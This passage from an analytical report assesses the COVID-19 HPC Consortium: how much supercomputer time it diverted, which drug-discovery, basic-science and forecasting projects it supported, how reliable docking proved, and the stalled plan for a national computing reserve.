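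According to insideHPC's *TACC’s Frontera HPC System Expansion for ‘Urgent Computing’* (2020), Frontera offered 70 million node-hours a year, so thirty per cent of half a year's supply is about 10 million. Its ordinary users include astronomers, climate scientists and materials researchers. Most of the COVID-19 jobs must have displaced other work, because researchers had asked for roughly three times the available capacity in the latest round of applications. Some may have filled gaps that would have stayed empty, since Stanzione put the machine's utilisation at 80 per cent or more, not at 95.

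The National Science Foundation and Dell paid for 396 extra nodes, which came into service in January 2021. In the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSF funds help expand Frontera to support COVID-19, hurricane research*, Stanzione says that the addition let the centre serve emergencies "without sacrificing the fundamental science" for which it had built the machine. Stanzione told users that the lost time was something "we can't get back". The new nodes supply nearly 3.5 million node-hours a year, so replacing the time used for the pandemic would take about three years if no other emergency needed them. However, TACC also meant them for hurricanes and earthquakes.

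The burden was lighter at Oak Ridge. By 23 April 2020 the centre had allocated about 1.25 million Summit node-hours to eight COVID-19 projects, some from outside the Consortium, and the projects had used 287,000. The whole allocation equalled 11 days of the full machine, or about 5 per cent of what Summit could deliver in the eight months from February to September.

OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre, reported that in 2019 about 60 per cent of its hours went to INCITE, 30 per cent to a second Department of Energy competition and 10 per cent to the director's discretionary programme. On the April figures, the COVID-19 projects needed about half of the discretionary time, so the large teams that had won time in competition need not have lost any. The losers were probably scientists who would otherwise have asked the director for a small award. Oak Ridge may have approved more COVID-19 projects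 after April, which would have taken up more of the discretionary time.

NERSC allotted 2.5 million node-hours on its Cori machine to COVID-19 research between April and early November, according to Berkeley Lab's *NERSC Supports COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2020). That is equivalent to running about 480 nodes continuously over that period.

Staff time is harder to measure than machine time, and in some ways it was scarcer. The Frontera project had the equivalent of about 30 full-time employees, spread over TACC and ten partner institutions. Stanzione reported that TACC's work on epidemiologists' model of the pandemic included rewriting bad code, cleaning data, building websites and drawing graphs. Staff at Oak Ridge were designing a secure way to process encrypted patient records on Summit while also handling the new proposals. Nobody seems to have added up these hours. Brase and colleagues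 wanted permanent staff for such work in future, which suggests that volunteers could not have kept it up indefinitely.

### Why the total is unknown

The total is unknown because each host kept its own accounts. The organisers never had time to connect every member's machines to the accounting system XSEDE already ran for the university supercomputers.

The published figures cannot be added together because they measure different things. Oak Ridge and NERSC reported the time they had allotted, and by late April the Oak Ridge projects had used less than a quarter of theirs. Stanzione reported time actually diverted. All three centres included COVID-19 work that did not come through the consortium. A node-hour also represents a different amount of computing on each machine. A Summit node has a peak speed of about 43 trillion calculations a second and a Frontera node about 5 trillion, so Summit's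 1.25 million node-hours represent roughly as much arithmetic as the 10 million that Frontera gave up. Oak Ridge could offer that amount with about 5 per cent of Summit's time, while Frontera's users lost 30 per cent of theirs. If the owners of the largest machines contribute first, a given amount of emergency computing disrupts a smaller share of each machine's ordinary work.

The gap in the accounts also affected decisions at the time, because the matching subcommittee had to place projects without shared records of how much time they were using on each machine. Brase and colleagues say that a common system would have helped the subcommittee greatly. The lack of shared records is a particular risk in a pool. In simulations by Zachariadis and colleagues, letting jobs move freely between linked machines could cut the average wait while piling work onto whichever machine received them. The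 subcommittee's members could at least speak up for their own machines, but it is impossible to check whether the burden was spread sensibly.

Even complete accounts would have had limits, because most centres charge for the nodes a job occupies, whether or not it uses them well. Users also tend to request more time than they need, because the scheduler stops jobs that overrun. Zachariadis and colleagues found that operators across Britain could say how full their machines were but not how much useful work the machines did.

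Still, the organisers could have worked out a rough total by asking every host for one usage figure per project and converting the figures into a common unit later. The hosts must have known what each project used, since they deducted it from the project's allocation, and Oak Ridge was already collecting weekly reports from its Consortium teams.

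## What scientific work came out of it?

The Consortium supported more than 115 projects, and Brase and colleagues credit them with over 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021. Most teams studied the virus's proteins or looked for drugs that might act on them, and a few of the candidate drugs worked against live virus in the laboratory. Fewer teams forecast demand for hospital beds, helped design medical equipment or modelled how the virus moves through the air in a room.

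### Topics and totals

The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's *Projects* lists 114 projects, with 54 under therapeutics, 33 under basic science, 26 under patients and one unsorted. Within therapeutics, 21 teams wanted to find or design small molecules, the type of compound in most pills. Another 14 worked on antibodies, vaccines or other proteins, and 11 hoped to reuse existing drugs. The basic science was mostly about the shape and movement of the virus's proteins. The patient projects covered epidemic forecasts, genetic studies of severe illness, diagnostic tests and simulations of air flow.

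The labels are rough. A simulation of antibody fragments from llamas and alpacas appears under epidemiology. Of the two projects under "supply chain and resource allocation", one forecast the need for hospital beds in California, and the other looked for rules to decide which patients should get scarce ventilators. Neither was about moving goods, so Brase and colleagues' statement that the projects extended to "optimizing medical supply chains" seems overstated.

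The projects leaned towards molecules because chemists and structural biologists already used supercomputers and could start at once. Most groups that worked with patients did not yet use them. Brase and colleagues say that patient projects became more common later, as more of these groups gathered large datasets and developed methods that needed heavy computing.

Eleven scientists led two projects each, often to continue their first, so the 114 projects had 103 leaders. The project list is a poor guide to results because its abstracts mostly describe what applicants planned to do. It also still marks 77 projects as active, although the Consortium stopped taking requests in May 2022.

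The figure of 70 products comes from the organisers, who do not separate papers from datasets. That is fewer than one product per project, though some teams had started only a few months earlier and journals take time to publish. Output was also uneven across teams. Guowei Wei's group at Michigan State University had ten papers accepted and two more under review, so if the 70 products include the accepted papers, this group produced up to a seventh of the total. Two papers made the covers of chemistry journals.

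### Looking for drugs by docking

Many drugs lodge in a pocket on a protein and stop it from working. Molecular docking uses a computer to estimate how well a molecule fits such a pocket. According to *Lessons Learnt from COVID-19*, a review of computational drug discovery, a search algorithm tries the molecule in many positions within the pocket. A scoring function then estimates how tightly the molecule would bind in each position, and the program ranks molecules by their best scores.

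A docking study produces a list of compounds worth testing. Its scores are approximate, because an accurate calculation of binding would take far too long for thousands of molecules. *SARS-CoV2 billion-compound docking*, which describes a very large set of docking results, says that the method is therefore most useful for finding first candidates. Aaron Frank of the University of Michigan wrote in an application to the Consortium that simple scoring functions produce many false positives, which waste laboratory time, and presumably many false negatives.

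Smith's work covered the whole sequence from docking to laboratory tests. The first screen, in February 2020, looked for compounds that would interfere with the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to ACE2, a protein on the surface of human cells. Proteins flex, so a compound that fits one shape may not fit another. Jeremy Smith and Micholas Smith therefore simulated the movement of the atoms first and picked out six shapes. They then docked more than 8,000 compounds, many of them approved drugs, against the spike protein alone and against the place where it meets ACE2. The job took days on Summit, when it would normally take months. Oak Ridge Today reported that the pair chose 77 compounds for further study.

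The Consortium project followed in April and was broader. Smith's team planned to model the virus's proteins in as much detail as possible, dock large libraries of compounds against them, test the best candidates in the laboratory and use the results to improve the next round. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for COVID-19 De Novo Drug Design* describes a Summit docking programme that covered nine protein domains, or sections of proteins, seven of them from proteins that help the virus copy itself inside a cell. Oak Ridge scientists shared their results with groups at the University of Tennessee Health Science Center and the University of Chicago, which had secure laboratories for handling live virus, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *ORNL scientists deploy creativity, speed to disrupt COVID-19*.

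Brase and colleagues report that experiments confirmed some of the predictions, identifying several new inhibitors of viral proteins and three approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious. Two of the compounds were in clinical trials as of March 2022. These results are good evidence that the team found antiviral activity, but much weaker evidence that it found a treatment, because drugs that stop a virus in a dish often do nothing for patients. Brase and colleagues don't name the two compounds or say whether the docking results led to the trials. Doctors can try an already approved drug fairly easily, and they may have had other reasons to do so.

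*Using Bayesian Optimization to Accelerate Virtual Screening for the Discovery of Therapeutics* (Pyzer-Knapp, 2020) tested a way to run the first screen without the world's fastest computer. Pyzer-Knapp, a researcher at IBM, treated the Smiths' published scores as unknown. The program looked up the scores of 15 random compounds, used them to predict which others might score well, looked up ten more, and repeated the process 50 times. In almost all of ten trials, it found the best-scoring compound within 500 lookups, about 6 per cent of the library. Pyzer-Knapp chose 500 because a more ordinary cluster could probably dock that many compounds in the time Summit took to dock all 8,000.

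The shortcut missed some of the other high-scoring compounds. That matters because the scores are so rough that the best drug may well be the compound in fortieth place. Pyzer-Knapp's result still suggests that better software could have replaced some of the computing that teams wanted in early 2020. It would have helped less with the largest searches. The billion-compound dataset came from docking more than a billion molecules against each of several viral proteins, and docking only 6 per cent of them would still have meant more than 60 million molecules per protein.

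Other Consortium teams tried to make docking more reliable. Stephan Irle of Oak Ridge took the top 1,000 candidates from Smith's group and planned to re-rank them with slower but more accurate quantum mechanical calculations, cutting the list to 100 before laboratory testing. ARIScience, a small company, simulated 1,213 approved drugs against viral proteins and then searched patient records for people who had taken the promising ones. Joy Alamgir, who led the project, reported that the drug interactions it had found were associated with nearly 25 per cent lower mortality from COVID-19. But Alamgir made that claim in an application for more computing time, and only a randomised trial could show that the drugs caused the difference, because patients who take a drug can differ from other patients in many ways.

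### The COVID Moonshot

The COVID Moonshot was an open project to design a new antiviral drug. It targeted the virus's main protease, an enzyme that cuts long protein chains into the working parts the virus needs to multiply. The project began with laboratory work on fragments, very small molecules that bind weakly to a protein and that chemists can enlarge or join together to make a drug. *Crystallographic and electrophilic fragment screening of the SARS-CoV-2 main protease* used X-rays and mass spectrometry to find 71 fragments in the enzyme's active site, the pocket where it cuts the chains.

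The organisers published their fragments and invited anyone to suggest molecules based on them. Within two weeks they received more than 2,000 designs, over ten times what they expected. PostEra, a company that used machine learning to choose which designs to make, asked the Consortium for computing time to handle the designs. Its project started on 7 April 2020 and ran on Amazon's cloud. By the time Brase and colleagues wrote, the Moonshot had laboratory results for over 300 of the suggested compounds, 20 of which were potent against the protease.

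The project continued long after that. Its 2023 results paper, *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors*, reports more than 18,000 designs, 2,400 compounds made in the laboratory and 10,000 measurements of how well they worked. The team found a new family of inhibitors that differs chemically from existing ones. The paper calls this family "lead-like", meaning it is a good starting point for a drug, but chemists would have to improve it and test its safety before patients could take it.

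Pharmaceutical companies beat the Moonshot to an approved drug. Regulators approved two that target the same enzyme, Paxlovid in 2021 and ensitrelvir in 2022, according to *Identification of SARS-CoV-2 Mpro inhibitors through deep reinforcement learning*. The approvals show that the Moonshot had picked a good target. The Moonshot's lasting contribution is probably its data, which it released without patents so that anyone can use them to work on drugs for other coronaviruses.

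The Consortium's part in this work was probably small. PostEra wanted computing power to sort designs, while volunteers supplied the designs and laboratories made and tested the compounds. The 2023 paper also credits "exascale molecular simulations". The Consortium's pool fell well short of exascale, so those simulations must have depended largely on computers outside the Consortium.

### How the virus works and how it changes

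Some of the clearest results came from basic science, where the simulation was the experiment. Ahmet Yildiz's team at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated how the spike protein opens. The three parts that grip ACE2 are hidden when the protein is closed. The simulations indicated that one of these parts needs to open only halfway for the protein to attach to a cell, whereas other scientists had proposed that the protein must open fully. The team published the work in *The Journal of Chemical Physics* in 2020.

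They then simulated the binding and found that changing one or two of the protein's building blocks did not break it, because it depends on many contacts over a wide surface. A small drug molecule that blocked only part of that surface might therefore have little effect. The team next studied nanobodies, small antibody fragments that can cover more of the surface.

James Gumbart's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology used Summit to study the sugar molecules that coat the spike protein and help hide it from the immune system. The simulations showed that the coating also makes the protein harder to open. In October 2021, Gumbart asked for more time on Summit to answer the reviewers of the resulting paper, which was under consideration at *Communications Biology*. This was slow by the standards of an emergency, since the group's first project had started in May 2020.

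Wei's project changed direction. In the April 2020 application, Wei proposed using deep learning to screen about 1,600 approved drugs and 5,000 experimental ones. The models would learn from about 17,700 known pairs of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, and from more than 80 structures of the virus's main protease. By 2022, Brase and colleagues instead praised Wei for predicting the virus's mutations and their effects on tests, vaccines and treatments. IBM provided the computing.

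The switch made sense because in April 2020 there were no vaccines for a mutation to weaken, and a year later new variants were a major worry. It also shows an advantage of the Consortium's light supervision, since Wei's group could apparently adapt its work as the pandemic changed without starting again. Mutation forecasts are also appealing because anyone can compare them with the variants that later spread. However, Brase and colleagues report only how many papers the group produced, not how many of its predictions came true.

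### Ventilators, hospital beds and classroom air

Amanda Randles of Duke University worked on the problem of sharing one ventilator between two patients, an emergency measure for hospitals that feared running out of ventilators in the spring of 2020. Sharing is dangerous if the patients' lungs differ, because more of the air goes to the patient whose lungs resist it less. Randles's collaborators had developed a device to correct the imbalance, and doctors needed to know which version to use for a given pair of patients.

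Randles's team wrote a program to simulate the air flow. They then used Microsoft's cloud to run it in advance for every combination of patients and ventilator settings that a doctor was likely to meet, so the doctor's app would only have to look up the answer. This was faster than running a simulation at the bedside, and it avoided the risk of an error in a fresh calculation. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, a fixed set of results to check.

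According to Brase and colleagues, the Consortium's computing enabled the Duke team to apply to the agency for emergency authorisation. They report neither a decision nor any patient treated with the device. Even so, the computing suited the need very well, because the calculation was large, the team needed it only once, and a doctor could use the result on a phone.

The California forecasts reached officials more directly. John Davis of the University of California, San Diego, set out to predict how many hospital beds, intensive care beds and ventilators each county would need in the coming week and up to six months ahead. The team paid particular attention to people with heart disease, lung disease or diabetes, and to people without stable housing. It used the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a model of how the virus spreads within and between counties. The California Department of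 Public Health published the forecasts, including predictions of deaths in each age group, on CalCAT, a website that collected COVID-19 models for the state.

Publication by the state is better evidence of use than most projects have. But CalCAT included several models, so a county official who read them might have followed a different one, or none.

Several other forecasting teams told the Consortium that they were already advising governments. Madhav Marathe's group in Virginia said it produced six or seven briefings and analyses a week for the Defense Department, the state's health department and other authorities. A team at Johns Hopkins University supplied projections to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and to health departments in California and Maryland. Duncan Watts's group at the University of Pennsylvania was helping Philadelphia's health department with its vaccination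 campaign. It had also found that the mobile phone location data behind many epidemic models could be misleading, and it asked for computing time to check three commercial sources. The teams made these claims in applications for computing time, so they had a reason to stress their influence. But the claims are specific enough to be checked, and inventing a client would have been risky.

Another San Diego project shows why speed can matter. The university was reading the genetic code of virus samples from its patients and from its sewage, which it collected daily at more than 100 points. To tell whether two cases belonged to the same outbreak, scientists had to place the samples on a family tree of the virus. Building the tree from scratch took one to two weeks, which was too slow to keep up with an outbreak. Siavash Mirarab's team had developed a faster method and asked the Consortium for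 enough computing to rebuild the tree twice a week.

Som Dutta of Utah State University studied how droplets carrying the virus spread through a room. Dutta used large eddy simulation, a method that calculates the larger swirls of air directly and estimates the effect of the smaller ones. It takes far more computing than methods that average out the swirls, but it shows more accurately where droplets go and how long they stay in the air. Dutta ran the simulations at the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

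When the project began in April 2020, scientists still disagreed about how much the virus spread through the air, and Dutta planned to model a hospital room to protect staff. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *From animation to medicinal plants, COVID-19 HPC Consortium broadens scope* reported Dutta's explanation that droplets smaller than five thousandths of a millimetre, such as those from talking, move at about the speed of the surrounding air. The air conditioning therefore determines where they end up. By 2022 Brase and colleagues had described a study of classrooms, which they called important for planning school reopenings, but they name no school or education authority that used it.

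Simulations of this kind are only as accurate as their assumptions about the room, so they need checking against real measurements. Bert Blocken's team at Eindhoven University of Technology had already measured the airborne particles that 35 people gave off while exercising in a gym. The team proposed to simulate the same gym, divided into 100 to 150 million small cells, and to compare the results with the measurements before recommending any change to the ventilation.

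### How much credit belongs to the Consortium?

The teams behind these results usually had other computers, other grants and several years of earlier research, so a paper that acknowledges the Consortium might have appeared without it. Relying on acknowledgements could also understate the Consortium's role, because some papers by Consortium teams do not mention it.

The Consortium gets too much credit for Smith's drug screening. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the laboratory's own research fund paid for the first screen, before the Consortium existed. The Consortium has a better claim to the confirmed inhibitors, which came from the longer programme that followed. Even so, Smith worked at the laboratory that owned Summit and had used the machine for this purpose two months earlier, so it is hard to believe that the work would have stopped without a White House partnership.

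One paper with ties to the Consortium doesn't name it. Babuji, Blaiszik and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting SARS-CoV-2 with AI- and HPC-enabled Lead Generation*, released data from Argonne on 4.2 billion molecules so that other scientists could train AI models to pick out possible drugs. Arvind Ramanathan, a co-author, led a Consortium project with much the same aim that had begun two months earlier. The acknowledgements thank the National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory and the CARES Act for funding, and computing centres at Argonne, in Texas and in San Diego for machines. All three centres belonged to the Consortium. A search for papers that mention the Consortium would therefore miss this one, although a count of everything its project leaders published would include it.

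A paper that thanks a centre such as Oak Ridge or Pittsburgh for computing time may have had no connection to the Consortium, because these centres also gave time to COVID-19 researchers outside it.

At least two of the projects built on work that began before they received Consortium time. The Johns Hopkins team had been developing its forecasting software since April 2020 and received Consortium time only in November 2021, so the Consortium helped to keep an established service going. Thomas Cheatham, the Utah professor who got approval in two days, planned to design drugs with a procedure that his team had already developed for Ebola. The National Science Foundation had funded that earlier work and provided 2 million node-hours on another supercomputer. Cheatham therefore needed the Consortium, or something like it, only for the new simulations.

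The case for the Consortium is strongest where a team had a large, well-defined calculation and no obvious machine of its own to run it on. Randles's ventilator tables fit this description, as does the work of Lawrence Shapiro's group at Columbia University, which was using electron microscopes to see how antibodies from recovered patients attach to the spike protein. The group had its own microscope and its first images, but Shapiro called the shortage of GPUs to process them "a major stumbling block".

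The organisers could have measured the Consortium's effect better. They turned down or lost more than 80 proposals, and those applicants form a rough comparison group. The Consortium added little beyond convenience if most of them found computing elsewhere and published at a similar rate, but a great deal if most gave up. The comparison would need some care, because reviewers presumably rejected the weaker proposals, which were less likely to produce papers anyway. But XRAS held the names of all the applicants, and a short questionnaire to both groups would have cost almost nothing compared with the machines.

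## Did the computing change the course of the pandemic?

The Consortium probably did little to change the course of the pandemic. The vaccines and drugs that prevented most deaths came from elsewhere, and many of the best results from its projects were in basic science. Some of its forecasting teams advised health officials, but nobody seems to have measured whether the advice changed their decisions.

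Brase and colleagues are nearly as cautious. They call the direct, near-term impact "mixed" and say the patient-related projects, which had the most direct path to such an impact, were less successful. Their assessment is credible because they ran the Consortium and had reason to claim a larger impact.

The National Science and Technology Council gave the computing more credit, saying that it had allowed researchers to develop treatments and vaccines. Its report is not independent, because Manish Parashar and Barbara Helland, who both sat on the Consortium's executive committee, helped to write it. The claim is also hard to believe for the first vaccines the public received, since Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, six days before the White House announced the Consortium.

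### Where the effective treatments came from

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that doctors had used against inflammation for about 60 years. In 2020 they disagreed about whether steroids would help COVID-19 patients or harm them. Oxford University's RECOVERY trial gave the drug to about 2,100 patients in British hospitals and compared them with about 4,300 who received only usual care. In June 2020 the trial's leaders announced that the drug had cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those receiving oxygen. The researchers chose the drug without using a supercomputer. They mainly needed thousands of patients and a procedure simple enough for busy wards.

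Nirmatrelvir, the active ingredient of Paxlovid, blocks the virus's main protease, the enzyme the COVID Moonshot also targeted. Pfizer's chemists started from a compound the company had designed in response to the 2003 SARS outbreak. They used computer models of the enzyme, as drug designers routinely do, but because they were improving a known molecule, they did not have to search through millions of unknown ones. *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors*, the Moonshot's results paper, traces the choice of target to the same period, when researchers showed that blocking the enzyme stopped the earlier virus in cell cultures. Among the designs from the Moonshot's volunteers, those based on known SARS inhibitors did best, while those based on docking did no better than those based on a chemist's hypothesis.

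Remdesivir, the first drug that American regulators approved for COVID-19, also predated the pandemic. Its maker, Gilead, had tried it on Ebola patients. In all three cases somebody already had a promising molecule, and most of the remaining work was testing and chemistry.

### How reliable was the docking?

More than a quarter of the Consortium's projects looked for small-molecule drugs or for existing drugs to repurpose, and many of them relied on docking. Outside reviews of docking against the main protease are discouraging.

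*Strengths and Weaknesses of Docking Simulations in the SARS-CoV-2 Era*, by Llanos, Gantner and colleagues, examined 168 docking studies that had appeared by the end of August 2020. About 58 per cent had checked their method, but often only by comparing their compounds' scores with that of a known inhibitor. Three had run a full test, in which the program must pick known inhibitors out of a mixture of active and inactive compounds. Only two reported any laboratory experiment on the compounds they recommended. Llanos and colleagues then tested three docking methods. All three placed known molecules in the right position in the enzyme, but none ranked a test set of compounds correctly, and a drug search depends on the ranking.

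*Haste makes waste* (Macip, Garcia-Segura and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 61 peer-reviewed papers that had docked approved or experimental drugs against the same enzyme. More than two-thirds included no validation. Two had laboratory confirmation, and one of those was earlier work by the review's own team. The papers also disagreed with each other, even when they used similar sets of drugs, the same enzyme structure and the same program. Seven picked remdesivir, which works on a different viral enzyme. More than five picked lopinavir, an HIV drug that showed little or no benefit in trials on COVID-19 patients.

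The reviewers also ran their own test, with five docking programs and 150 known inhibitors, and found that a compound's score was a poor predictor of its strength. When they added compounds that the Moonshot had found inactive, the scores did not distinguish them from the active ones. *Garbage in, garbage out* reports a similar failure with more reliable test data. Docking scored 0.484 in that test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

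The two reviews probably overlap, since they cover much the same months and the same enzyme. They also provide little direct evidence about the Consortium, because the most popular program in both was free and didn't require a supercomputer. Unlike most teams in the reviews, Jeremy Smith's team at Oak Ridge had its candidates tested in the laboratory. Still, if the programs rank candidates little better than chance, a faster computer only produces more candidates, without making each one more likely to work.

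Researchers got better results when they used more computing on each molecule. *Identify potent SARS-CoV-2 main protease inhibitors* describes a screen of existing drugs with free energy calculations, which are slower than docking but model the binding in more detail. Laboratory tests confirmed 15 of the 25 drugs it selected. This is the best argument for giving drug researchers a supercomputer, because most of them lack the computing power to run such calculations on a large scale.

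Laboratory work between rounds of computing also helped. In *Ultralarge Virtual Screening Identifies SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors with Broad-Spectrum Activity*, researchers docked 235 million compounds and tested the top hundred, of which three worked. They also docked millions of enlarged versions of a fragment that X-ray experiments had found in the enzyme, and tested 93, of which five worked. Further chemistry produced a potent inhibitor that stopped several coronaviruses in infected cells.

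### Folding@home

Folding@home was a larger pool of computers than the Consortium. The project, which began in 2000, simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. Each machine downloads a small piece of a simulation, runs it and sends back the result. In less than three months of 2020, the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million.

*SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Folding@home peaked at 1,010 petaflops, five times Summit's speed and well above the 600 petaflops of the whole Consortium. The estimate is based on a count of devices, because volunteers could switch their machines off at any time. The machines contacted the project's servers only at the start and end of each piece of work, so Folding@home could take only problems that split into independent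 parts.

Protein simulation is easy to split across many computers. The project simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein movement, whereas a typical study covers a few millionths of a second. The simulations showed the spike protein opening much wider than it does in laboratory images, which explained how some antibodies reach parts of it that had seemed buried. They also revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins where a drug might fit.

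Those pockets are only suggestions for future drugs, but Folding@home also did work that was immediately useful. It ran free energy calculations on all of the Moonshot's more than 20,000 designs to help chemists decide which to make. In three rounds of design, the predictions broadly matched the strengths that laboratories later measured, though they were less accurate in one round. They also pointed chemists to a change in the molecule that was a step toward the project's lead compound.

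In those rounds the calculations averaged 80 GPU-hours per compound. At that rate, 20,000 designs would need 1.6 million GPU-hours, or about two and a half days on all of Summit, even if its GPUs were no faster than the volunteers'. The Consortium therefore had enough computing to do the same work. The Moonshot's greater advantage was probably a steady supply of chemists and laboratories to make and test the recommended compounds. Even so, by 2023 it had a lead compound but not yet a drug.

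### EXSCALATE4CoV and the raloxifene trial

The European project EXSCALATE4CoV, which had €3 million from the European Union, got further than most because its screening led to a trial in patients. According to *Existing osteoporosis drug shows potential for treating COVID-19*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service, the project used supercomputers to screen 400,000 molecules and then tested 7,000 of them in the laboratory. It chose raloxifene, an osteoporosis drug with a known safety record.

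The project announced its choice in June 2020, and Italy's drug regulator approved a trial that October, as the European Commission's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported. *EXSCALATE4COV*, a notice from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, described a plan for up to 450 participants in the first phase. Recruitment began on 22 January 2021 and was "greatly slower than expected", according to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Multicenter, adaptive, randomized, placebo-controlled, double blind, parallel-group Phase 2/3 trial* (2022). The sponsor, the Italian company Dompé, ended the trial in June 2021.

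*A phase 2 randomized, double-blinded, placebo-controlled, multicenter trial* (2022) reports the results for the 68 people who had joined. After a week, swabs found no virus in 7 of 19 patients on the lower dose, 4 of 18 on the higher dose and none of 14 on a placebo. The result for the higher dose could easily be due to chance. The trial also did not show that the drug kept patients off oxygen or ventilators. According to the register, 10 of 18 patients on the lower dose needed neither after two weeks, compared with 8 of 17 on the placebo. The trial had so few patients that it could have missed a real benefit.

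It is also uncertain how much the choice of raloxifene depended on the supercomputers. The drug also acts against influenza A, Ebola and hepatitis C, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Entry Can Be Mimicked in C. elegans Expressing Human ACE2*, so somebody might have tried it on COVID-19 anyway.

### Why so little reached patients

Raloxifene's history shows how hard it was to turn a computational result into a treatment, and more computing would not have helped. The project needed at most a few months to find the drug. It then spent a year getting a trial approved, started and stopped, and still had no clear answer on whether the drug worked.

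A trial that is already running can test a drug much faster. *Antiviral efficacy of molnupiravir versus ritonavir-boosted nirmatrelvir* describes one that tested several drugs side by side and could add new ones. It began giving patients nirmatrelvir on 6 June 2022. Eleven weeks later, with data from only 12 patients on the drug and 20 without it, the results met the trial's rule for showing that a drug clears the virus faster. Nirmatrelvir is probably a stronger drug than raloxifene, so its effect is easier to see, but the researchers also did not have to set up a new trial.

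Laboratory capacity was also short, because one round of tests was often not enough. *Lessons Learned From Limited Overlap of 15 In Vitro COVID-19 Drug Repurposing* (Tomezsko, Phillipson and Walsh, 2023) compared 15 laboratory screens of existing drugs. Only 30 of their 304 top candidates appeared in more than one screen. This limited overlap also makes docking harder to judge. Of the drugs that docking rated most highly in *In silico analysis of SARS-CoV-2 proteins as targets for clinically available drugs*, 17 had also worked in a published laboratory screen and 72 had not. Some of those 72 might have done better in a different laboratory.

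**Patient data.** The Consortium could lend machines but had no medical records to share. At a meeting of modellers and supercomputing experts, four people who had built epidemic models said that much of the data they needed was out of reach or in a form that software could not easily read (Stevens, Ozik and colleagues, 2023, *NSF RESUME HPC Workshop*). They reported that some hospitals renamed their spreadsheet columns from week to week, which broke the programs that read them, and that legal restrictions on sharing meant long waits before modelling could begin. *Pandemic Informatics* calls good data an "even more fundamental need" than computing power. Madhav Marathe, one of its authors, had experienced both needs while leading a forecasting project in the Consortium.

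Brase and colleagues agree with the National Science and Technology Council that the patient and epidemic projects could have been much more useful if the consortium had worked with the health and emergency agencies earlier. The projects needed a route into medical trials, which the National Institutes of Health fund; better data, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collect; and a list of what hospitals were short of. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which organises relief, could presumably have helped with the list, and the other two agencies with the trials and data. Several forecasting teams did have their own links to state and city health departments, and all four modellers at the workshop said that public health officials had used their systems. The modellers were describing their own work, but their accounts suggest that a team with a client could be useful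 without national coordination.

Brase and colleagues suggest that groups working on patient care did less well partly because they had less experience with supercomputers. The workshop supports this. Researchers with access to supercomputers often struggled to run and debug their models, and many lacked software engineers, partly because grants rarely pay for long-term technical staff. Some modellers later decided that their models had been more complicated than necessary. Those teams might have done as well with a smaller computer and a good programmer.

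The Consortium required all work to be publishable. This excluded many of the organisations best able to turn a result into a treatment, because a company developing a drug normally keeps the molecule secret until it has applied for a patent. Brase and colleagues think the rule probably reduced the Consortium's impact, especially on private work on treatments and patient care. The National Science and Technology Council adds that a computing pool restricted to fundamental research would be inadequate for cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and many defence uses.

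The rule may have done less harm in 2020 than the leaders feared. A company of Pfizer's size can rent computing time on a commercial cloud, so the rule probably hurt small firms most. Openness also allowed Macip and colleagues to test docking on inactive compounds, because the Moonshot had published its failures, which drug companies seldom do.

The shortage of trials and data probably mattered most among these obstacles. Even if the pool had accepted secret work from expert users, it would still have produced candidates faster than anyone could test them. Inexperience is the weakest explanation, because the chemists were expert users and few of their results reached patients either.

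### Was it worth doing anyway?

Defenders of the Consortium can reply that basic research takes a long time to become useful. The research behind nirmatrelvir, for example, was about 17 years old when Pfizer took it up again. *Discovery of Highly Potent Noncovalent Inhibitors of SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease* (Okabe, Carney and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the drug company Takeda and the software firm Schrödinger started with a virtual screen and developed very potent compounds that block the main proteases of several coronaviruses. The paper appeared in October 2025, long after the emergency. Simulations from 2020 could be similarly useful in a future outbreak.

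This is a good argument for funding such research, but a weaker one for giving it priority. A simulation that will help somebody in ten years can wait a few months for an ordinary review, and astronomers and climate scientists can keep their computing time. Priority was easier to justify in March 2020, when there was no vaccine and nobody could tell which projects would produce useful results quickly. By mid-2021, it was much harder to justify for basic science.

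The Consortium cost little new money, although it took staff time and delayed other research. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people and did trillions of dollars of economic damage, so even a small chance of finding a useful drug a few months earlier was worth a good deal of lost computing time. Trying it looks like a sensible decision, even though it mostly failed to help while the emergency lasted.

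Better evidence could change that judgement. The most useful step would be to find out, for every compound that Consortium teams recommended, who tested it, whether it entered a trial, and whether the trial's organisers chose it because of the calculation. Trial registers and protocols hold much of this information. Smith's team could start by naming the two of its compounds that were in trials in 2022.

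To find out whether the forecasts made a difference, someone would have to ask health departments which decisions they based on them, then compare the forecasts with what happened and with the results of simpler models that run on a laptop. California would be a good place to start, because the state published forecasts from several teams side by side. If officials opened wards or moved ventilators because of a Consortium model, and a simpler model would have misled them, then the computing probably saved lives, a benefit that counting papers would miss.

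## What became of the plan for a permanent computing reserve?

The United States does not appear to have a working computing reserve. A White House council proposed one in October 2021, the government later set up a small pilot office, and officials held one tabletop exercise and one workshop. Congress seems never to have passed a bill or an appropriation for the reserve. The government has meanwhile put far more money into shared computing for everyday AI research, through programmes that use parts of the plan but do not provide for emergencies.

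### Seven responses to a public request

The Consortium's leaders wanted a permanent successor while their own projects were still running. On 22 December 2020, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2020) asked the public for ideas about a National Strategic Computing Reserve, including which emergencies should activate it, who should lend the machines and what the lenders should get in return. Responses were due by 16 January 2021, less than four weeks later.

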